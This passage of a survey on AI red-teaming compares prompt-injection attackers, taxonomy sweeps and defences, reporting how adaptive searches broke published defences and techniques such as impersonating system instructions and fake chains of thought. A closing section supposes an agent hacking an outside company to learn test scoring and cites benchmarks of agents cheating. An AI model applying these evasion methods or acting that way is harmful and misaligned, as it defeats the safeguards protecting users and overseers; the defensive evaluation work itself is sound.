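A tester can remove much of the inflation by having people read the successes on queries that only one attack seems to have broken. In a grid of 100 queries and 36 attacks, they would read at most 100 of the 3,600 replies. If the judge has a 1 percent false-positive rate and its errors are independent, about 30 percent of the queries that no attack actually broke will have at least one false success, but only 5 percent will have two or more. Reading the single successes would remove about five-sixths of the falsely broken queries. The readers shouldn't know which attack produced a reply, in case they expect some attacks to work better than others.

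The tester should also repeat those attacks. A second flagged reply makes a random scoring error less likely, but a person still has to read it in case the judge made the same mistake twice. A real success may not recur. Hughes and colleagues found that successful prompts often failed when they sent them again. One confirmed success is enough to prove a weakness, and the repeats show how often an attacker could exploit it.

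Finally, the tester should report how often the judge errs on each attack family. This requires people to label a random sample of replies from every family, including replies that the judge marked as failed attacks. To show with 95 percent confidence that the judge's false-positive rate for a family is below 1 percent, they would need about 300 replies that people labeled as failed attacks, none of which the judge marked as a success.

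A reader can then correct the family's success rate. If the judge catches a share *t* of real successes and wrongly passes a share *f* of failures, rearranging a formula that Nguyen and colleagues give yields

real success rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose two families both have a reported success rate of 5 percent, and the judge correctly identifies 85 percent of real successes in each. If it wrongly counts 1 percent of failures as successes in one family and 4 percent in the other, the real success rates are about 4.8 and 1.2 percent.

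## Fixed templates, success-driven search and taxonomy sweeps compared

Even when every recorded success is real, a broad test may beat a fixed library for reasons that have little to do with breadth. Its attacker may learn from failures or make more attempts. Several experiments, most of them on agents, help separate these causes. False successes are less of a concern with agents than in the jailbreak studies, because a program can usually check what an agent did.

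### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed sets of attacks or fairly weak searches not adapted to the defence. For each defence, the researchers chose the adaptive methods they expected to work best and checked the successes by hand to rule out scoring errors.

| How the defence works | Defence | ASR under adaptive attack |
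|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
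| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The researchers tested two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, with both fixed and search-based attacks. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while a genetic search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on the same benchmark. A developer who ran only the stock attacks would have missed almost all of the weakness that the search exposed.

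The successful attacks weren't especially varied, though, and the adaptive attackers often succeeded by executing a familiar kind of attack well. Against the defences that rely on training, the reinforcement-learning attacker mostly impersonated the system's own instructions, which would count as structural spoofing in PIAtlas. Against the defences that add instructions, the researchers saw no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without the defence.

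MELON is a partial exception. The search succeeded against it 76 percent of the time without details of how the defence works, and 95 percent of the time when the researchers supplied full details. The rate rose because the search quickly arrived at conditional injections, which can evade MELON's rerun and which benchmarks seldom include. The adaptive search therefore filled a gap in coverage without using a taxonomy.

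The number of attempts may also explain much of the difference in success rates. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case, or 160 in all, and it updated itself between sessions. An attack with an independent 2 percent chance per try would succeed at least once in 160 tries 96 percent of the time. Repetition could therefore, in principle, raise a success rate like the 2 percent that Meta SecAlign's developers reported to above 90 percent. It would achieve less in practice because real scenarios differ in difficulty. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that took, and they report no control in which the fixed attacks got as many tries.

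The same problem affects their finding about people. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the entrants in their online competition collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with hundreds of people who were competing for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning as it ran, so it doesn't show how well one skilled tester would do.

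### Six attackers on the same scenarios

Damianakis and Psounis ran a more controlled comparison, testing several attackers on one target, the open model Qwen3.6-35B, with AgentDojo's 949 scenarios. They capped each attacker's computing, including a share of any earlier training, at roughly what AutoPI's full taxonomy sweep used. Because some attackers use far more computing per attempt than others, the number of attempts varied widely.

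Two of the attackers are prepared before the test. PIMiner builds a library of strategies and then draws on it. Climbing the Hill is an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant targets.

| Attacker | Attempts per scenario, at most | ASR | Techniques with a success (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template from AgentDojo | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| Taxonomy sweep | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
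| Taxonomy sweep, rewriting each failed line three times | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| Rewriting the fixed template | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |

The technique counts for the last two attackers come from longer runs of 100 attempts, in which their ASRs rose to 65.4 and 87.4 percent. AutoDojo, another adaptive attacker, skips AgentDojo's hardest setting. On the other three, it broke 62.2 percent of scenarios, compared with 73.6 percent for the full sweep and 86.9 percent for rewriting the template.

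Repeatedly rewriting one template broke far more scenarios than sweeping the whole taxonomy. The fixed template broke 98 scenarios. Adding one line for each of the 132 sub-techniques raised the total to about 230, and rewriting each failed line three times raised it to about 405. Rewriting only the template broke about 647. The slightly larger number of attempts doesn't explain the difference, since the rewritten template had already broken 67 percent of scenarios after 529 attempts.

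The two strategies also broke mostly the same scenarios. Together they broke 670, or 70.6 percent, so the sweep added about 23 scenarios, or 2.4 percentage points, to those that rewriting the template had already broken. Roughly 300 scenarios had survived the rewritten template, and the sweep broke fewer than one in twelve of them. Like attack D in the ten-query example, the sweep had a respectable success rate, but few of its successes were new.

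The apparent contribution of breadth therefore depends on the starting point. The full sweep would raise ASR by 32.5 points for a developer who had used only the fixed template, but would barely change it for one who had already refined the template thoroughly.

Repeating the template word for word would hardly have helped, because the researchers set Qwen to always choose its most likely next word. The rewriting may still have worked more because of variation than learning. Every reported run with rewriting used the judge's diagnoses of earlier failures. Without a run in which the generator produced 600 variants without the diagnoses, we cannot tell how much they contributed. Hughes and colleagues got good results against chatbots with purely random changes to a prompt.

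Concentrating on a productive technique also worked against Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted attacks far less often when Google DeepMind's attacker had to use turn injection. But a tester first has to know which technique to concentrate on. AutoPI could start from a strong template that AgentDojo's designers had written for the same scenarios. On a target that nobody has studied, a taxonomy sweep is one way to find a starting point.

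Preparation can replace much of the effort during a test. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6 percent of the scenarios on its first attempt, almost the same share as the full sweep broke with up to 529 attempts. Its training took about 90,000 runs of the target models and, by the researchers' estimate, at least 78 hours of GPU time. PIMiner broke 31.9 percent on its first attempt, but it had built its library on AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. A tester facing a new model wouldn't have that advantage.

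Comparing tools with equal GPU time makes sense when developers will run them on their own models. This favours AutoPI, whose attempts take about 0.6 seconds each, against at least 4.7 for Climbing the Hill and 14.5 for PIMiner with training included. But for an outside attacker, who risks being caught with every failed attempt, 41 attempts are much safer than 601, and the trained model's lead is larger than it appears from the attack success rates.

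### More kinds of failure

The sweep does better on technique coverage, the measure Damianakis and Psounis designed it for. The full sweep succeeded at least once with 31 of PIAtlas's 34 techniques, or 91 percent.

The same measure works for broader or narrower units. The sweep covered all six classes but only 78 of the 132 sub-techniques, or 59 percent. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill also covered all six classes, so counting only classes would show no difference between the three.

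Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful injection three times without seeing which attacker had written it, and a technique counted if at least two of the three labels included it. The labels describe the finished text rather than what the attacker intended, which matters because the generator doesn't always follow its instructions. Only 78 percent of the successful lines from the basic sweep showed the technique that AutoPI had specified.

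Each rival method's successes are very similar to one another. More than 99 percent of Climbing the Hill's successes contain a claim of authority, about as many present the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task, and 95 percent include an argument that the agent has an obligation. PIMiner's three most common techniques appear in 93, 74 and 72 percent of its successes. No technique appears in more than 72 percent of the full sweep's successes.

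Damianakis and Psounis also measure how much two successful injections by the same attacker differ. They calculate a distance by dividing the number of techniques the two injections share by the number that appear in either, then subtracting the result from 1. If one injection uses techniques A and B and another uses B and C, they share one technique out of three, so the distance is 0.67. The average distance was 0.75 for the full sweep, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill.

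A technique can count as covered after very few successes. The full sweep's 16 successes with scenario framing made up about 4 percent of the scenarios it broke, but four of the 31 techniques covered. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each succeeded once with scenario framing.

An attacker with many successes has more chances to show a rare technique, so the researchers drew random samples of 98 successes from each attacker and counted the techniques in them.

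| Attacker | Techniques in all successes | Average in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Full sweep | 31 | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 |
| Rewriting the fixed template | 20 | 14.9 |

The sweep keeps its lead, but its margin over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. This is partly because AutoPI tries the fixed template first, so about a quarter of the full sweep's successes come from one text and show the same techniques. On the scenarios that the template doesn't break, with 132 successes each, the sweep leads PIMiner by 26.0 techniques to 20.8.

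The labelling adds some uncertainty in both directions. A typical injection from one of the rivals has five or six sub-technique labels, while a line from the sweep has about two. Each label counts towards coverage even if the injection would have worked without that element, which favours the rivals. But Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of the labelling calls, and the researchers excluded the affected texts. On AgentDojo, this removed 10 percent of PIMiner's broken scenarios, 5 percent of Climbing the Hill's and at most three per run of AutoPI's, so the rivals' measured coverage may be slightly too low.

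Each of the 34 techniques succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B for at least one attacker. Three of them (fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal) never succeeded for the full sweep but did for at least one rival, so the sweep's failures did not show that the model could resist them. Six others, including encoding, language switching and fiction, succeeded only for AutoPI.

Some blanks may only reflect the order of the sweep. AutoPI tries obfuscation near the end, so it never tests those techniques in scenarios where an earlier attack has already succeeded. Continuing the sweep after a success would fill some of the blanks but require much more testing.

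The extra kinds of failure matter most when repairing a model. In L. He and colleagues' experiment, training on attacks that clustered around two templates left a model slightly more vulnerable to another family of attacks. A developer might therefore prefer the sweep's 405 varied successes to twice as many from Climbing the Hill that resemble each other. This is a guess, because Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a model on either set.

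### A tougher target and an unfamiliar benchmark

The results against Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, are too sparse to rank the attackers. Of 97 AgentDojo scenarios, the fixed template broke four, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each, and AutoPI's full sweep broke six. Because AutoPI starts with the template, its 44,500 runs of the agent added only two successes to the template's four.

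The paper's abstract reports 20 to 50 percent higher ASR and 25 to 400 percent higher class-level coverage against Haiku than rival adaptive attackers achieved. The ASR range comes from six successes versus five, and six versus four on the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo can run. The coverage range comes from five classes covered versus one to four for the rivals. One more success for a rival would change these percentages a lot.

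Narrow and broad tests can give similar results, as they did for Haiku. Replaying the template gave an ASR of 4.1 percent, the most thorough attackers reached 6.2 percent, and running both AutoPI strategies raised the figure to 7.2 percent. The small gap may mean that the model resists most techniques, or that the mid-sized open model that wrote all of AutoPI's injections isn't a strong enough attacker to find Haiku's other weaknesses.

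The second benchmark, IPI Arena, shows how the methods perform without a good template. It has 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer control. A scenario counts as broken only if the attack meets every criterion, which often includes hiding the harmful action from the user. On Qwen3.6-35B, AgentDojo's template broke none of the scenarios. With 529 attempts each, the full sweep broke 14 and rewriting the template broke 12.

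The two strategies thus rank in the opposite order from AgentDojo, although a difference of two scenarios could easily be chance. The overlap is more informative. With equal computing, rewriting the template broke 11 scenarios and the two strategies together broke 16, so the sweep added five, or about 12 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points on AgentDojo. A broad sweep seems to help more when the tester has no good attack to refine.

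PIMiner broke 16 of the 41 scenarios and Climbing the Hill broke 15, each slightly more than the sweep. But PIMiner's developers had built its library on 20 of those scenarios. On the other 21, the sweep broke 10, PIMiner 9 and Climbing the Hill 8.

The ranking on technique coverage also reverses on IPI Arena. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner's injections showed 16.9 techniques on average, Climbing the Hill's 13.5 and the full sweep's 8.8. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this mainly to the small sample, which favors attackers that pack several techniques into one injection. PIMiner's injections averaged 5.2 technique labels each, and the sweep's averaged 1.6.

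The paper supports this explanation by cutting the AgentDojo results to eight successes, at which point PIMiner leads there too, by 14.3 techniques to 10.1. The sweep leads only from about 60 successes onwards. On IPI Arena, the generator also declined some of the attackers' goals and produced no usable line for 24 percent of the sweep's attempts. The explanation is plausible, but it means the sweep's lead in coverage depends on having a target weak enough to provide dozens of successes, which current commercial models may not be.

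To test added defences, the researchers switched to a fixed library. They took one successful injection from each scenario that AutoPI had broken and replayed it once, unchanged, with each of three defences around the model. On the 351 scenarios that all three could handle, the injections succeeded 7.7 percent of the time against Progent, 2.6 percent against DRIFT and 8.3 percent against ROPE. Damianakis and Psounis present these rates as lower bounds, since AutoPI could not adapt its injections to the defences. Given the results for the 12 defences, these rates call for the same caution as any other score from replayed attacks.

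### Searches that aim for variety

Other success-driven searches narrow much as the rivals on AgentDojo did. Damianakis and Psounis note that two of PIMiner's seven strategies supply about 80 percent of the examples it learns from. They also note that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teamer, collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. Rewarding a search only for success does little to push it towards other methods once it finds one that works.

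*Rainbow Teaming* (2024), by Samvelyan and colleagues, seeks an attack for every cell of an archive, according to Damianakis and Psounis, who treat it as the jailbreak precedent for their own measure. Each cell pairs a category of risk with a style of attack. A hundred successes in one cell would leave the others empty, so the method has to search the other combinations too. Ferret, another method from 2024, fills the same kind of archive.

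*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents and measures what happens without it. The tool's Explore component proposes tests of consequences and routes that haven't yet produced a success, while its Exploit component repairs near misses and extends attacks that already work. Each test combines a consequence, an injection method and an environment, for example an unauthorised email, a false action item and a calendar. Every distinct combination that succeeds at least once counts as one vulnerability.

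| Version of the tool | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Removing Explore reduced the number of vulnerabilities found far more than removing Exploit did, even though the exploit-only version succeeded more often. The version with both components found the most vulnerabilities and had the highest success rate. Some of that gain may come from running more tests. Each component can propose up to eight tests a round, so the combined version could run twice as many if each kept its quota.

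The 96 vulnerabilities involve 43 consequences but only six injection methods. Explore mostly found new things to make the agent do and new places to plant the text, so ASPIRE offers much better support for testing many harms and delivery routes than for testing many attack wordings.

ASPIRE's attack success rates can't be compared directly with AutoPI's, because ASPIRE reports the share of individual tests that succeed, while AutoPI reports the share of scenarios broken within hundreds of attempts. AutoPI's full sweep broke about 405 scenarios in 305,400 runs, so its success rate would be roughly 0.1 percent by ASPIRE's measure.

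The comparison with rival tools has a similar weakness. On AgentDojo, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target, ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4 percent of tests, while the two published attack methods that He and colleagues ran succeeded in at most 0.7 percent. But those methods had to achieve the benchmark's fixed goals during its fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE chose its own goals and wrote the user's requests. Its high rate shows that the agent has many weaknesses outside the benchmark's list, but it doesn't show that ASPIRE would have done better on the listed goals.

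When they compared three added defences, PI-Guard lowered the share of successful tests the most, but MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities (18.8 percent, against 12.5 percent for PI-Guard), so a developer might want both measures. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

Giving each method the same number of queries can at least rule out the possibility that one finds more weaknesses only because it tries more prompts. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several methods this way on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their own method starts from seed prompts in six threat categories, including data theft, misuse of tools and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It then mutates the prompts and keeps those that work better or add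 variety.

A coverage requirement stops it from neglecting a category. Coverage of a set of prompts *A* is

*C*(*A*) = (1/*k*) Σ 𝟙[max over *p* in *A* of *V_j*(*p*) > *τ_j*]

where the sum runs over the *k* categories, *V_j*(*p*) is the detector's score for prompt *p* in category *j*, and the bracket counts as 1 if the best score in the category passes its threshold *τ_j*. With six categories, a thousand successes in one category give the same coverage as a single success there, one sixth.

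The method found 47 vulnerabilities that the researchers counted as valid. AdvPrompter, an automated jailbreak generator, found 23, template attacks found 18 and human experts found 12. The method's additional finds don't come from extra queries. Wei and colleagues report that removing the coverage requirement creates blind spots.

But their method both adapts and enforces breadth, so the totals don't show which of the two contributed more. The comparison also favored their method, because they chose the six categories and built the detector, and a tool designed to produce jailbreaks would not be expected to do well at finding sandbagging.

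Capital One ran the cleanest test of adaptation by itself. WildTeaming, an existing framework, draws at random from about 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 jailbreak tactics and gives the combinations to an attacker model. Capital One's researchers kept the same pool but added a small learning program that favours combinations similar to those that have already worked. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, this more than doubled WildTeaming's attack success rate over 10,000 trials on three open models.

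Both versions had equally broad material, so the difference came from learning which parts to use. The learning version also broke a wider range of distinct queries, so adaptation need not reduce variety. However, an attacker with twice as many successes would probably break more distinct queries anyway, and the article gives no comparison at an equal number of successes. The successful attacks fell into categories that the original dataset already documented, so learning did not extend the pool.

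There is more reason to doubt the scores here than in the agent experiments, because the main judge was Llama Guard 2, an automated classifier. A program that learns from a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit its mistakes. The researchers checked a subset of the results with HarmBench's classifier, which also makes many mistakes.

### Measures chosen by their own authors

In each of these studies of broad search, the researchers' own tool comes first on a measure of variety that they defined. Damianakis and Psounis wrote the taxonomy that guides AutoPI and then used it to score AutoPI, which raises a circularity problem. He et al. count combinations that their tool was built to find, and Wei et al. count vulnerabilities in categories that their method must cover.

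None of this makes the results false, but some deserve more trust than others. The full sweep's ASR was 42.9 percent, against 68.2 percent for rewriting one template and 84.1 percent for a trained rival. These figures come from AgentDojo's own checker, and they don't favor taxonomy sweeps. Neither do the three techniques that only rivals made work, or the poor coverage on IPI Arena. The paper reports all of these findings despite a clear incentive to play them down.

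The claims of large leads in variety most need outside confirmation. Damianakis and Psounis knew of no public code for ASPIRE, so they couldn't run it against AutoPI, and the two tools' coverage figures measure different things. AutoPI's code and successful attacks are public, so another team could label those attacks with a taxonomy that wasn't used to produce them and check whether the sweep still shows more variety.

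## What developers' red-teaming and real incidents show

To test whether its models will help with weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic picks about ten queries and has people spend thousands of hours trying to get the models to answer them. This approach looks like the opposite of broad coverage and suits that danger, and its results also show how much the choice of queries matters.

### Few queries and a long search

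*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these exercises. Anthropic built filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the filtered model through a bug bounty that paid up to $15,000 a report. About 183 took an active part, all working on the same ten queries, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total.

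Sharma and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain, because they were concerned with attackers who lack scientific training. Such a person would need detailed answers for many separate steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an attack that works on one query in ten would be of little use. In a simple model of the danger, Sharma and colleagues give the attacker a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten steps that each need a detailed answer, and the chances are independent, the attacker completes it 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰).

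Ten queries are enough to show that an attack isn't universal, since a universal attack wouldn't fail on four or five of them. Adding hundreds of queries about harassment or copyright would only take hours away from the search for a universal attack. The queries covered a narrow range, but participants could try any attack they liked, and they used role-play, encodings, gradual conversations and many other types.

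None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten queries with even half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five queries, and no participant had fully detailed answers to more than six across all their reports.

In the same exercise, though, union coverage, the share of queries answered by at least one participant, was 100 percent at the half-detail standard. Even the most resistant query was answered in four reports. A group that pooled its reports would therefore have had at least a partial answer to every query. Some of those answers were worth less than their scores, because the best reports mostly exploited the scoring by rewording queries in innocuous terms or drawing out very long replies. But a developer worried about organised groups would want the pooled figure as well as the count of universal jailbreaks.

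More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest query, over seven times as many as for the hardest. A tester who kept only two or three of the ten queries could have made the filters look much stronger or much weaker. Sharma and colleagues recommend picking questions that a real attacker would need answered. This choice matters more in a narrow test than in a broad one, where a few odd queries barely change the average. A test limited to weapons also leaves out every other harm, including psychological manipulation, where Claude Fable 5.1 did worst in Franco's grid.

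In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on newer filters with eight queries. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers.

| Filters | Messages sent by red-teamers | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
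| Earlier design: separate checks on prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| New design: reply checked together with prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| New design with a cheap first stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The earlier design had survived the first bounty, yet four of the 13 flaws found in it let users get answers to all eight queries, after what the finders reported as an average of 27 hours' work. The most likely reason is that the first prototype was stricter. It refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to accept, while Cunningham and colleagues set the later version to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. A finding of no universal jailbreaks therefore applies only to the system tested, at the setting used.

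Red-teamers found one high-risk flaw in the earlier design for roughly every 53,000 messages, so replaying a library of a few thousand attacks could easily have found none. They also found too few flaws to compare the designs with confidence. If the first two designs in the table were equally weak, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that the second accounted for two or fewer of the 15 flaws found in the pair.

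The search was more useful for finding weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues identified two classes of attack that got past the earlier filters and changed the design to counter both. They found these classes by giving skilled people time and money, rather than by working through the categories of a taxonomy.

### What developers run besides fixed sets

Developers release most major models with a system card, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. The warning Damianakis and Psounis quote, that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security, comes from one of Anthropic's cards. Rawat and colleagues had used the same phrase in 2024.

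Anthropic now tests agents with an outside benchmark and with adaptive attackers on several surfaces (settings where the agent encounters untrusted material), such as coding and computer use. In other recent cards, Anthropic adds a live bug bounty. Many of the categories are public in the section headings, but they are harms and surfaces rather than attack families. The harms include eating disorders, election integrity and influence campaigns.

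Prompt injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on where the model was tested. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a system through a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1 percent. A developer who tested only the coding environment would have missed this weakness, however many attack families the test contained.

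The later models do better, but a model that resists every attack in one setting can still fail in another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. For Claude Opus 5, the rate was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A few attacks on Opus 5 still succeeded in Gray Swan's more general test.

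OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave only one score for prompt injection, based on known attacks on connectors. OpenAI also opened a bounty for universal jailbreaks. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the card's tests thin and doubted that they would detect new dangerous abilities or new kinds of misbehaviour. He suggested that each company run every test that any of them runs, which would be an easy way to broaden testing.

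The GPT-5.5 card was a poor guide to OpenAI's private red-teaming. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026), the July announcement of its automated red-teamer, that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. GPT-Red learns by attacking a set of models that learn to resist it at the same time. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3, so the work had begun before the GPT-5.5 card appeared.

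GPT-Red succeeded on 84 percent of a set of unfamiliar scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded on a small share. It also found what its makers consider a new type of attack, the fake chain of thought, in which the target treats planted text as its own earlier reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) quotes one of GPT-Red's makers on how persistently it explores an attack once it has found one. That persistence helps measure a weakness but could also narrow the search.

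The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), describes the attacks as strongly diverse, based on qualitative inspection. Counts by technique would be easier to check, which matters because GPT-Red collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. The fake chain of thought would probably count as structural spoofing in PIAtlas, so a taxonomy can contain the right class for an attack before anyone has thought of it.

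Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed is less than 1 percent. In the comparison quoted on Schneier on Security, attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time. The two tests use different kinds of injection and different scenarios, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone. Still, testing a model against the attacker it trained with is no substitute for an outside test.

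Google DeepMind also has an adaptive attacker, which it ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash both without restrictions and limited to one technique. Smaller teams can expand a fixed set of prompts mechanically. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes how a security team expanded 808 seed prompts from five datasets into about 15,000, using eight attack strategies that range from direct requests to conversations of up to 20 turns. The team names the datasets and strategies, so readers can see what it tried. However, the seeds came from existing datasets, and only the longest conversations depended on the target's replies.

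Gray Swan, an outside tester, publishes results for 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, along with the nine risk areas it tests, so readers can see which harms are covered. It draws its attacks from public competitions but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

### When defenders know the categories

Publishing a test's categories may weaken the test. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) argue that defenders who see a taxonomy in advance strengthen the system against its categories, so red-teamers who work through those categories find less. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, universities and government projects, and grouped the answers into themes. They recruited participants through social networks and referrals, and more than half had under a year's experience.

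The evidence for this is slight. It comes mainly from one participant, an outside expert, whose manager told the red team to avoid strategies already documented online because the engineers would have fixed those weaknesses. Nobody measured whether the engineers had done so. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that managers shouldn't assume it. They used a search to refine familiar impersonation attacks, and the refined attacks broke defences that developers had trained against known injections.

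A test may also find less because the defenders have fixed the whole category, in which case the lower score is accurate. But if they have only blocked the published examples, new attacks from the same category will still work. A tester can tell which has happened by writing new attacks for old categories, which is what that manager discouraged. Elsewhere in the study, though, Ren and colleagues recommend that red-teamers use taxonomies to compare strategies and find blind spots.

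Their interviews give stronger evidence about another kind of fixed list, the keyword list. The same outside expert received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce any of them. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list and discussed only the assigned words. Such lists are long, but every item tests for the same kind of failure.

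Some of the obstacles were unrelated to the choice of tests. Eleven participants said that red-teaming began only after the software was built, when changes are expensive. One said his boss had hinted that the defending team should win. In a company like that, managers would ignore most of the additional findings from a broader test.

### Training on a narrow set of attacks

The attacks defenders train on partly determine whether they fix a category or only its examples. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case in which training left a model slightly more vulnerable to an unseen attack family. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results, which are less alarming.

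The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on fixed attacks and new ones from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. The new attacks mostly followed two templates. The table compares the model before and after training.

| Measure on AgentDojo | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of one unseen family, InjecAgent's | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Average ASR of unseen fixed attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% |
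| ASR of an adaptive genetic search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User tasks completed when nobody attacks | 61.9% | 49.5% |

The rise in the first row amounts to 21 more successes in 420 cases. Over all the unseen fixed attacks, the average success rate fell by about two-fifths, so training on a narrow set did protect the model against much that it hadn't seen. But a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the attack family whose success rate rose. The agent also became noticeably worse at its ordinary work. The comparison is with an untrained model, so it doesn't show whether RL-Hammer's repetitive attacks or the fixed ones caused the rise.

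He, Wang and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for finding strategies unlike its earlier ones. They divided each run into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. With the reward, the success rate of another unseen family of attacks fell from 50 percent in the first phase to 20 percent in the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20 to 25 percent. These trends suggest that variety helps, but the two runs ended only five points apart. Their finished defence, RETA, also trains the model to reason about whether an action serves the user's task. It kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10 percent.

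A later comparison by the same team is more relevant to choosing a red-teamer. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attackers on Qwen3-4B and trained a defender on each one's successful attacks.

| Attacker that supplied the training data | Its own ASR during training | ASR of the strongest unseen attack on the trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% |
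| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% |

The attacker with twice the success rate produced the weaker defender. The researchers attribute this partly to both attackers repeatedly rewording a few strategies. The comparison is inconclusive because the two attackers also differ in other ways. But it gives some support to the guess that a developer repairing a model might prefer AutoPI's varied successes to a larger number of similar ones. It also shows that developers who compare red-teamers by ASR, the usual measure, can choose the wrong one for that job.

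Anthropic trained its filters broadly but tested them narrowly. Sharma and colleagues generated training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, then varied them by translating, paraphrasing and applying known jailbreak techniques. Filters trained on more kinds of variation generally did better. A later version blocked over 95 percent of attacks built from techniques left out of the training variations, while the model without filters blocked 14 percent. Anthropic chose both the training variations and the held-out techniques, so this test is easier than a bounty.

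### Failures without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a developer tests how well its agents can hack, and the agents, unprompted, break into an outside company's systems to learn how the test is scored. Even a complete grid of queries and attacks would miss this failure, because every cell starts with input from an attacker.

Testers can look for this kind of behaviour, but they need scenarios in which nobody attacks the model. One Gray Swan benchmark records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 such scenarios. Developers also need containment and monitoring, which can limit the damage from failures that no test anticipated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists sandboxes for models during research, close monitoring when the company's own staff use them, and procedures for responding to incidents.

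Individual cases can't show how often a broader test would have caught a failure. The public hears much more about failures that appear after release than about those developers found and fixed beforehand. It is also easy to add a missing category to a taxonomy after an incident reveals it.

A developer could collect better evidence by recording its taxonomy and test results before each release, then checking whether each later failure belonged to a cell that was tested and passed, listed but not tested, or missing from the taxonomy. The share of failures in listed but untested cells would show how often testing more of the taxonomy might have helped.

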